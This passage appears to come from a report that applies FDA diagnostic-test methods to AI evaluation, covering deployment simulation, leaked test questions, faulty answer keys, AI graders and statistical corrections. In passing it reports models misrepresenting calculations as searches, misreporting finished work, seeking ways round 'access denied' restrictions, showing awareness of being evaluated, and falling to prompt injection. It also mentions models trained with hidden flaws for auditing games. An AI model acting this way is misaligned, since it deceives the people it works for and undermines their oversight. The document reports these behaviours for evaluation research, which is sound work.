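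One example is the factuality test in the GPT-5.6 system card, which uses conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI counted errors of any kind and also measured how often each new model repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a stronger caution about this sample than before, saying that the company expects the error rates on it to be much higher than the true rates in use.

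Such a sample can support a comparison of models on difficult conversations, but the comparison may be biased against the older model. Suppose two models each get a tenth of all conversations wrong, but tend to fail on different ones. If an evaluator collects the first model's failures and runs both models on them, the first will fail again on many and the second on few. The second will look much better, but the result would be reversed if the evaluator had collected the second model's failures instead. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for another test in the Astra card. The prompts in that test were written to get round the safeguards of OpenAI's earlier models, and the company says those models' lower scores are "expected". For the factuality test, the fairest comparison is probably between models that were all released after the conversations were collected.

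User flags also miss the errors that people don't notice. An invented court case that a lawyer looked up may end up in the sample, but a slightly wrong drug dose that nobody questioned will not. So the sample overstates how often the model makes mistakes, yet may omit the most harmful ones.

The sample cannot give the rate in actual use, and good evidence now shows how far off such an estimate might be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models produced disallowed content on OpenAI's hard prompts with how often the same models did so in real conversations. The table gives some of the figures for GPT-5.

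| Type of content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Hard-prompt rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1% | 5.6 | about 910 |
| Harassment | 24.1% | 32.0 | about 750 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% | 69.4 | about 80 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% | 35.2 | about 50 |

GPT-5 failed on nearly the same share of hard prompts about self-harm as about sexual content, but in real use its failures on sexual content were 12 times as common as those on self-harm. The last column varies so much that dividing the hard-prompt results by a constant would not give the real rates. Comparisons between models were not always reliable either. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

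### Replaying real conversations

To estimate rates in use, OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation, which comes close to the consecutive sampling that medical researchers recommend. Williams and colleagues, who work at the company, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
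3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for the AI graders, and measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

The last step sets the method apart from most AI evaluations because it shows whether the forecast was right. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. In the table above, the estimates from the hard prompts were up to 900 times too high, although nobody had designed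 those prompts to estimate rates.

The simulation was also better than the hard prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. The sample is small, and three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had failed on any of the prompts about extremism.

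For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts publicly before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. Simply assuming that every rate would be the same as for the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those categories matter most for a decision to release a model, but a developer does not know in advance which they are.

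The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does sums with its web browser but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. They write that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

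By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI was using the method in its safety reporting, though only for Sol. It forecast that Sol would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI tested each category for a change at a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed by chance. It also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the outcome with what had happened. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, such as misreporting finished work. These figures measure how faithful the simulation is, but they do not test a forecast. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it later changed its methods too much to check them fairly.

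In the FDA's terms, the replayed conversations are stored specimens. They come from people who used the previous model, and a more capable model may attract different requests. Williams and colleagues also excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A company that plans to have a model read contracts therefore cannot assume that the forecasts apply to its own staff.

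The method also has limited ability to detect rare failures. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for this in the calculation, as medical researchers do for rare diseases. This would not help with dangers that no earlier conversation could have brought out, so developers still need tests aimed at particular dangers.

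A simulation also loses much of its value if the model can recognise it. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify test conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of the tasks from traditional evaluations. The results are less reassuring for newer models doing more complicated work. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in its written reasoning in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. The difference in flags remained about as large when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, but this check cannot detect awareness that a model does not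 write down.

Only developers have access to recent private conversations, but outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues tested it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. An independent evaluator could therefore have produced a rough estimate without the company's permission, at least for ordinary chat.

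### Test questions that leak into training

A sample can cover the full range of uses and still mislead if the developer built the system on the same cases. Developers of medical AI are supposed to use separate sets of images for training the system, adjusting its settings and testing it. Chalkidou and colleagues warn that testing on development data can overestimate accuracy. This overlap can happen by accident in screening programmes, where the same people come back every few years and a woman's old scan may be in the training set while her new one is in the test set. Images from distant hospitals are therefore a better test than later images from the same hospital.

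The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models. They are trained on vast amounts of public text from the internet, where many benchmark questions are available with their answers. A model trained on a question may recall the answer, in which case its score does not show how well it would do on a new question.

Evaluators can measure how much leaked questions inflate a score by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), with about 1,200 new problems modelled on a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. The study shows that leaks can inflate scores, but all the models it tested are now obsolete, so it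 doesn't show how much leaks inflate the scores of current models.

Safety evaluations can have the same weakness when a developer trains and tests a model with the same kind of attack. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to try to take control of the model. The company used an automated system called GPT-Red both to generate attacks for training and to test the trained model. Successful attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold improvement. On 1,810 attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside security company, the success rate fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold improvement. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because Gray Swan counted whether any of 15 attempts succeeded. Still, a buyer should give more weight to Gray Swan's figure, since attackers will not limit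 themselves to the methods OpenAI trained against.

For other tests in the same card, OpenAI did keep training and testing apart. In one set of prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards, half came from an attacker system that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also built some evaluations after Astra's training had finished. In one of these, the model meets a restriction such as an "access denied" message, and the evaluators record whether it looks for a way round. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra cannot have trained on those particular cases, so the result is better evidence of a general improvement than a score on an old public benchmark.

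Even a secret test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 200 cases and publishes the best result. That result will average about 85% by chance alone. Chalkidou and colleagues recommend testing only a limited number of versions on each set, and stating in advance how the developer will choose them. AI developers rarely report how many versions of a model they tested on a benchmark before release, so readers usually cannot tell how much of a small improvement is due to selection.

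## What counts as the right answer: reference standards and AI graders

For every case in a study, someone has to establish the correct result. In medicine this can take a biopsy, a second laboratory method or months of follow-up. The FDA's guidance explains what a manufacturer may claim when this check is too expensive, disputed or impossible. People who evaluate AI systems have the same difficulty with free-text answers. Experts can judge whether an answer is right, but they cannot read the hundreds of thousands of answers a large evaluation may produce, so developers often rely on AI graders.

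### The FDA's four cases

What a manufacturer should report depends on whether a reference standard exists and whether the study can use it.

| Situation | What the FDA recommends | A counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A reference standard exists | Apply it to everyone and report sensitivity and specificity | Arithmetic problems with verified answers |
| It exists but is impractical for every subject | Apply it to a subset and adjust the estimates | An AI grader marks every answer and experts check a sample |
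| None exists, but experts could construct one | Construct it independently of the new test's results | Doctors agree on criteria for a good diagnosis |
| None exists and nobody can construct one | Report percent agreement only | Translations of a text that scholars read in different ways |

The second situation is common and can lead to verification bias, which arises when evaluators check only some cases against the reference standard and the test result affects which ones they check. Suppose 1,000 people take a test. It detects 80 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are not. The reference standard is a biopsy, which doctors perform on all 170 people who test positive but on only 83 of the 830 who test negative. Those 83 biopsies find 2 of the 20 cases the test missed. Among the people who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 80/82, or 98%, and specificity is 81/171, or 47%.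 The true figures are 80% and 90%. If the doctors chose the 83 people at random, an analyst can remove the bias by counting each of them ten times.

AI evaluators run the same risk when they use the grader's verdicts to choose which answers to check. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people labelled 400 short answers, half of which the grader had marked right and half wrong. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and is 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always match. It was 0.95 between the two people, 0.97 between the grader and one of them, and 0.93 between the grader and the other.

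These are excellent results, but a sample split this way does not directly give the grader's sensitivity. If people overturned 2% of the verdicts in each half, the grader would have caught 98% of the wrong answers in the sample. Now suppose it marks 10% of all answers as wrong. At the same overturn rate, out of 10,000 answers it would flag 1,000, of which 980 are wrong, and pass 9,000, of which 180 are wrong. It would therefore catch 980 of 1,160 wrong answers, or 84%.

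In the third situation, a panel of experts agrees on clinical criteria to serve as the reference standard. The FDA recommends that the panel set these criteria before anyone collects a specimen, if possible, and that the test's label describe them. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) similarly used expert panels to score diagnoses by language models. An AI jury, which combines several graders, scored 300 of the same diagnoses, and new human panels scored 30 of them again. For the quality of the main diagnosis, the rank correlation with the original panels' scores was 0.68 for the AI jury and 0.40 for the new human panels. The jury may be a good substitute for the panels, but if two groups of experts agree so loosely, the standard itself is uncertain, and readers need to know that before relying on any accuracy figure based on it.

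### When only agreement can be measured

In the fourth situation, a manufacturer compares the new test with another method that may be wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but the FDA asks manufacturers to call the results positive and negative percent agreement. It also says that predictive values cannot be calculated, because nobody knows who has the condition.

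The change of name matters because two methods can agree and both be wrong. In the FDA's example of 220 people, the new test and an older method agree on 211, but both are wrong about 7 of those. Agreement also depends on how common the condition is. When the FDA reduces the share of ill people in its example from 23% to 7% without changing how either test behaves, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%.

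A poor comparison method can make a perfect test look bad. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated studies in which a language model reads radiology reports and labels each patient as ill or healthy, and researchers then use the labels to judge a second AI system. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients are ill, and the labels are right about all of them but also mark 10% of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. A perfect system flags the 1,000 ill patients. Because 1,900 patients have the label "ill", its apparent sensitivity is 1,000/1,900, or 53%. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for labels with a specificity of 95%, but the result would then be 69%.)

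Percent agreement suits translation because experts can differ about what counts as an error. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of three language models and the study's author separately labelled 500 items translated from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel flagged 97.4% of the items the author considered wrong, but the author considered only 64.5% of the flagged items wrong. Either figure could be called "agreement between the panel and the human". Because of this kind of ambiguity, the FDA asks manufacturers to state exactly which calculation they made.

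### Errors in answer keys

A benchmark's answer key may be wrong, even though having a key seems to put the benchmark in the first situation, since software can compare each answer with it. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong, and recent audits have found error rates from almost zero to more than half.

Some of these audits were done while building new benchmarks. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) adapted English question sets for Korean speech, and AI reviewers found errors in 5.1% of 4,308 answers. Most were in one set, Web Questions, where the question often allowed several answers or the right answer had changed over time. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations. GPT-4 had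 helped to produce the answer key, and in one case it had apparently used a patient's haemoglobin value as the albumin value. Some questions had no valid answer, and the study proposed keeping them and counting an abstention as correct.

The most thorough recent audit is by Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They asked physicists to examine questions in their own subfields from six physics benchmarks. On two of these, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the physicists checked every question they were assigned. They counted a question as faulty if its answer was wrong or it left out an assumption a solver would need.

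| Benchmark | Faulty questions or answers | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| BBH-test (reasoning) | 1/1,000 (0.1%) | AI reviewers |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 28/1,000 (2.8%) | AI reviewers |
| Web Questions (general knowledge) | 134/1,000 (13.4%) | AI reviewers |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculation) | 279/1,047 (26.6%) | An AI auditor |
| CritPt (physics research) | 21/56 (37.5%) | Physicists |
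| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter physics) | 30/50 (60%) | Physicists |

The AI auditors can be wrong too. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven of their reviews. By the score method, that result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 65%, and the reviews did not measure how many errors the auditor missed.

Errors in an answer key distort the scores of the best models most. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model never gives those wrong answers but misses 1% of the other questions. Its measured error rate is about 6%, and about five sixths of that comes from errors in the key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, point out that developers rarely revisit an answer key after releasing it, and that later benchmarks often copy from earlier ones, including their mistakes.

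### Rechecking only the disagreements

An obvious way to handle a doubtful answer key is to recheck the answers that don't match it. Diagnostic laboratories used to do this, and the FDA calls the practice discrepant resolution. In the FDA's example, the new test and the older method disagree about 9 of the 220 people. The laboratory runs the reference standard on those 9, and its results match the new test in 8 cases. The laboratory then changes those 8 results in the table, which raises agreement from 211/220 (95.9%) to 219/220 (99.5%).

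The FDA rejects the revised figure. Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody rechecks the agreements, so the figure can only go up. Deciding each disagreement with a coin toss would also raise it. The 7 people both methods got wrong still count as successes in the table. The FDA says a valid estimate requires a true reference standard and a check of at least some of the cases where the two methods agree.

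To limit the physicists' work, Ansari and colleagues used a procedure much like discrepant resolution on four of their six benchmarks. They rechecked only questions for which the scoring system had rejected every answer by GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 250 such questions, 143 were faulty. In another 95, the question and key were sound, but the scoring system had rejected a correct answer. For example, some scoring software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key contained √6P/18, which is equal to it. The model had made a real mistake on only 12 questions.

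The physicists' findings about those 250 questions are convincing, but the corrected scores need more careful interpretation. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy rose from 47% of 202 questions (about 96 correct answers) to 79% of 116 (about 91). The rise came entirely from removing 86 faulty questions, all of which the model had failed in the runs used for the audit. Nobody checked 104 of the remaining 116, because the scoring system had already accepted at least one of the model's answers to each.

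This probably does not overstate the model's ability by much, since a wrong answer to an open-ended physics question will rarely match a wrong key by luck. But it could distort a comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% on these questions before the audit, and 78.7% and 75.7% after it. Some of the later 3-point gap may have arisen because the audit removed faulty questions that Sol had failed and kept faulty questions that only Fable had failed.

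CMT-Benchmark provides stronger evidence because the physicists checked all 50 questions, whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They repaired 29 and removed one. Sol's score still rose from 61% to 87%, so the main conclusion, that the original benchmarks greatly understated the models' abilities, does not depend on selective rechecking.

Other evaluators have reduced the problem with less work. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic language model, reviewed every question that at least one of several strong models had failed, so that the selection did not depend on a single model. It did not review questions that all the strong models had apparently answered correctly.

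*From Small to Large* (2026) came closer to the FDA's advice. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer key for a set of medical questions without seeing the models' answers. It reviewed 445 questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve models in the study had missed, and a random 60 of those that all twelve had solved. It objected to the key on 136 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, rejected 11 of those objections. Removing the other 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points but hardly changed the ranking. No clinician has yet confirmed the objections, and an AI auditor may share mistakes with the models whose scores it corrects.

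### Grading a model with a close relative

The FDA also objects to comparison methods that use the new test's own result. For example, a laboratory might order an extra test only for people the new test flags, then combine all the results into a final diagnosis. The new test has then helped determine the diagnosis it is compared against, so the two will tend to agree too often.

A similar problem arises when a developer uses a model to grade its own answers or those of a closely related model. If the grader learned the same false fact as the model being tested, it will accept the error. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the grader shares 6 of those mistakes. If the grader is otherwise perfect, the measured error rate is 4% instead of 10%.

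Graders may also prefer text that resembles their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research in which graders recognised their own output and scored it higher, and later work linked the preference to how familiar the text was to the grader. A developer can test for this by comparing a grader's agreement with people on its own answers and on another model's. In the study with 400 short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded answers that it and GPT-4o had each written half of, and it agreed with people about as closely on its own as on GPT-4o's. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, avoided the issue by not using graders to mark models from their own family. This is a sensible default, but it does not help if models from different companies make the same mistake.

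Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025), three researchers at the FDA, write in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* that an AI grader used to monitor a medical product after release should first be shown to replicate human assessment. It would also need periodic checks, because any error it makes carries over into the assessment of the product. Their paper does not represent FDA policy.

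### How well AI graders match people

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI graders for medical tasks. When studies compared their graders with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but reliability varied widely between tasks. Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match, because a grader can match at least one of several experts more easily than it can match most of them.

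Agreement between human experts is a useful comparison for an AI grader, since a grader can hardly agree with two experts more than they agree with each other unless it errs in the same direction as one of them. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers and an AI grader decided whether answers to Brazilian university entrance questions met 200 criteria. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the criteria, while the grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and the other on 87%. The gap is larger when measured by kappa, which was 0.82 between the reviewers and 0.69 and 0.64 between the grader and each reviewer.

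The direction of a grader's errors also matters. The grader in *BLUEX v2* was mostly too lenient, which the paper describes as preferable in a benchmark for ranking models. But when a benchmark measures hallucinations, leniency is dangerous because the published rate leaves out the errors that the grader accepts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, found the opposite tendency, toward strictness. It includes the full table for GPT-4o's answers, from which readers can calculate the remaining figures.

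| | People: wrong | People: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: wrong | 27.1% | 10.8% | 37.9% |
| Grader: right | 0.9% | 61.2% | 62.1% |
| Total | 28.0% | 72.0% | 100% |

Human graders marked 28.0% of the answers wrong and 72.0% right. The AI grader caught 96.8% of the wrong answers but accepted only 85% of the right ones, often rejecting answers that were correct but lacked detail. Overall agreement was 88.3%, but the AI grader marked 37.9% of all answers wrong, about a third more than the human graders did.

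### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the share of responses it flags. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a grader, "positive" means the response contains an error, so sensitivity is the share of wrong answers it flags and specificity is the share of right answers it passes.

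The grader flags some wrong answers correctly and some right answers by mistake. The flagged rate is therefore

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 8% of an old model's answers and 6% of a new model's. The old model's true error rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/0.75, or 4%, and the new model's is (0.06 − 0.05)/0.75, or 1.3%. The developer might announce a 25% reduction in errors when the true reduction is two thirds.

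This happens because most of the grader's flags can be false alarms. If the old model gives 10,000 answers and 400 are wrong, the grader flags 320 of the wrong ones. It also flags 5% of the 9,600 right answers, so 480 of its 800 flags are false alarms. The new model gets nearly as many false alarms, because almost all of its answers are also right.

The result is sensitive to the grader's specificity. If that is 92% instead of 95%, the grader will flag 8% of answers even when all of them are right, so the old model may have made no errors. For the new model the formula gives −2.8%, which is impossible, so one of the inputs must be off, by chance or otherwise. Hallucination rates of a few percent, like those OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in ChatGPT conversations, are in this range. A reader cannot interpret them without knowing how often the grader flags a correct answer.

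Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They call a response positive when it is correct, so their sensitivity is the specificity used here and vice versa, but the estimates are the same.

### The interval and the cost in human labels

In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that takes this into account. Apart from some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

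[F(1 − F)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/w + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/c] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

F is the fraction of answers the grader flagged among the n that only it has marked, r is the corrected error rate, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled w answers as wrong and c as right. The 95% interval is r plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

For the old model in the example, suppose people have labelled 100 wrong and 100 right answers. Even if the grader has marked an unlimited number of others, the interval is 4% plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, which includes zero. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the grader's specificity. If the grader passed 95 of the 100 right answers, its true specificity could be from 89% to 98%, and ruling out a specificity of 92% would take more than 300 labelled right answers.

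Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then dividing the remaining labels according to a formula. In this example, the formula would assign about 170 of the 200 labels to right answers and 30 to wrong ones, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 4.3 points. In their own illustration, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That case is unusually favourable because its figures imply a true accuracy of zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same grader and a true accuracy of 50%, 200 evenly divided labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

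A developer who has 200 human labels could also estimate the error rate from those labels alone. If people labelled 200 random answers and found a 4% error rate, the interval would be roughly plus or minus 2.7 points, which is narrower than either of the corrected intervals. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the correction can beat human labels alone at any level of accuracy. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, was good enough, though the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

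### The prediction-powered estimator

An alternative method, prediction-powered inference, starts from a random sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. It subtracts the share that people mark wrong from the share that the grader marks wrong, then subtracts that difference from the grader's share for the other answers. Suppose people find errors in 3.8% of the sample and the grader flags 8.4%. The grader's rate is 4.6 points too high, so if it flags 8.0% of the other answers, their estimated error rate is 3.4%.

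A refined version gives the grader less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate elsewhere − flagged rate in sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. For the grader in the example, the best λ is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 3.8 + 0.39 × (8.0 − 8.4), or 3.6%.

The table compares the methods when the true error rate is 4%, there are 200 human labels, and the grader has marked a very large number of other answers. The figures are approximate.

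| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 wrong and 100 right answers | ±5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, 30 wrong and 170 right answers | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±2.3 points |

Even with the best method, the grader adds only as much information as about 80 more human labels. A developer who wants to measure a low error rate therefore still needs people to read a fair number of answers.

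Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large random samples the prediction-powered estimator has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator unless the grader is perfect. They also tested both estimators on data from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders, and human choices for a tenth of the comparisons (40 to 50 per pair of models).

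For several combinations of grader and models, 90% intervals based on the uncorrected scores never contained the true rate in 1,000 random repetitions. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they barely narrowed down the true rate. The refined prediction-powered method gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide that contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as intended.

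### When the corrections fail

The prediction-powered method needs a sample that resembles the answers under study. Lee and colleagues showed that it becomes biased when the sample and those answers differ in accuracy, even if the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Suppose a developer reuses a sample in which half the answers are wrong, and the grader from the example flags 42.5% of them all, which is 7.5 points too low. Adding 7.5 points to the old model's 8% gives 15.5%, although the true rate is 4%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 4%, because it corrects the 8% using only the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

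This seems to be a great advantage, because a developer could measure a grader once and use it for every new model. At an error rate of 4%, people would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen answers to find 100 wrong ones, so it is very tempting to reuse old labels. If the grader does behave the same way with two models, a mistake about the grader's specificity also affects the difference between their corrected rates less than it affects either rate. The difference equals the gap between the flagged rates divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so specificity affects only the denominator. In the earlier example, a specificity of 92% instead of 95% would lower each corrected rate by about 4 points but change the difference only from 2.7 points to 2.8.

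But a grader's accuracy can vary with the text it grades. Garcia and colleagues report that VeriFact, a system that checks hospital summaries, matched the reference standard for 93% of sentences in AI-written summaries but only 67% in human-written ones. In the earlier example, suppose the grader's specificity is 95% for the old model but 97% for the new one, perhaps because the new model writes more clearly. The new model's true error rate is then 3.9% instead of 1.3%, and almost all of the improvement disappears.

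*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a much larger failure with real models. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using two graders. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. Using one set of human labels for both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other, and neither interval came near the true difference. The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but by only about 12 points.

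The cause is the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 0 for a test with no diagnostic value and 1 for a perfect one. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs. For one of Fiedler's graders, the index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the grader could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

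Separate labels for each model helped but did not solve the problem. With them, Rogan-Gladen gave intervals more than 90 points wide. The refined prediction-powered method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true lead of 4.8. On mathematics questions, where the graders were better and the models almost equal, the prediction-powered intervals contained the true difference, but Rogan-Gladen with shared labels again wrongly put Gemma behind. Fiedler's warning signs had looked favourable in that case, so favourable signs do not guarantee a sound comparison.

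Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index for each model, with intervals, and weaken their claims when the index is low or differs between models. For a single model with a representative sample of human labels, the refined prediction-powered method is the best choice on present evidence. The Rogan-Gladen correction is useful when the labels come from other data, provided someone has checked that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers.

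Vossler and colleagues proved that evaluators with no human labels can still rank models if the grader marks each answer as right or wrong, does better than chance, and makes errors at the same rates for every model. Under those conditions, a model with more errors will be marked wrong more often given enough data, although sampling error can hide small differences. With three or more grades, such as poor, fair and good, the true ranking may be impossible to recover even from unlimited data. Even a correct ranking does not show how often each model is wrong, so the top-ranked model could still make too many errors to use.

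## Whether a safety evaluation can detect the problem it looks for

How much a clean result from a safety evaluation should reassure anyone depends on the evaluation's sensitivity. Suppose 100 models go through an evaluation that never raises a false alarm, and 20 of them have a dangerous ability. With a sensitivity of 90%, the evaluation finds 18 of the 20 and clears 82 models, of which 2 (2.4%) are dangerous. With a sensitivity of 20%, it finds 4 and clears 96, of which 16 (16.7%) are dangerous. A developer could report "no dangerous ability found" after a clean result from either evaluation, but a clean result from the second only lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 16.7%.

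### How laboratories check a test

Before trying a new diagnostic test on patients, a manufacturer usually establishes the test's limit of detection, the smallest amount of a substance that it finds reliably, which by convention means in at least 95% of attempts. For a virus test, technicians add known amounts of virus to virus-free specimens and lower the amount until the test starts to miss it. They commonly confirm the limit by testing 20 samples containing that amount and requiring at least 19 positive results. This is a fairly loose check, since 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 76% to 99%.

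Once the test is in use, each run includes a positive control, which contains the virus, and a negative control, which does not. If the positive control comes out negative, perhaps because a chemical has spoiled, the laboratory discards the patients' negative results. If the negative control comes out positive, the samples may be contaminated. Anyone who has to judge a result, such as a faint line on a strip, should not know which samples contain the virus.

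A safety evaluation could use controls as diagnostic tests do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, so outside evaluators with access to Astra could use it as a positive control for any new cybersecurity evaluation. If the evaluation did not detect this capability in Astra, nobody should trust its results for other models.

To make spiked samples for hidden flaws, researchers train a model to have a known flaw, then ask auditors who do not know what it is to find it. Researchers call the model a "model organism", after the mice and flies used in biology, and the exercise an auditing game. Because the researchers know the right answer, they have the reference standard that an ordinary safety evaluation lacks.

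### Auditing games

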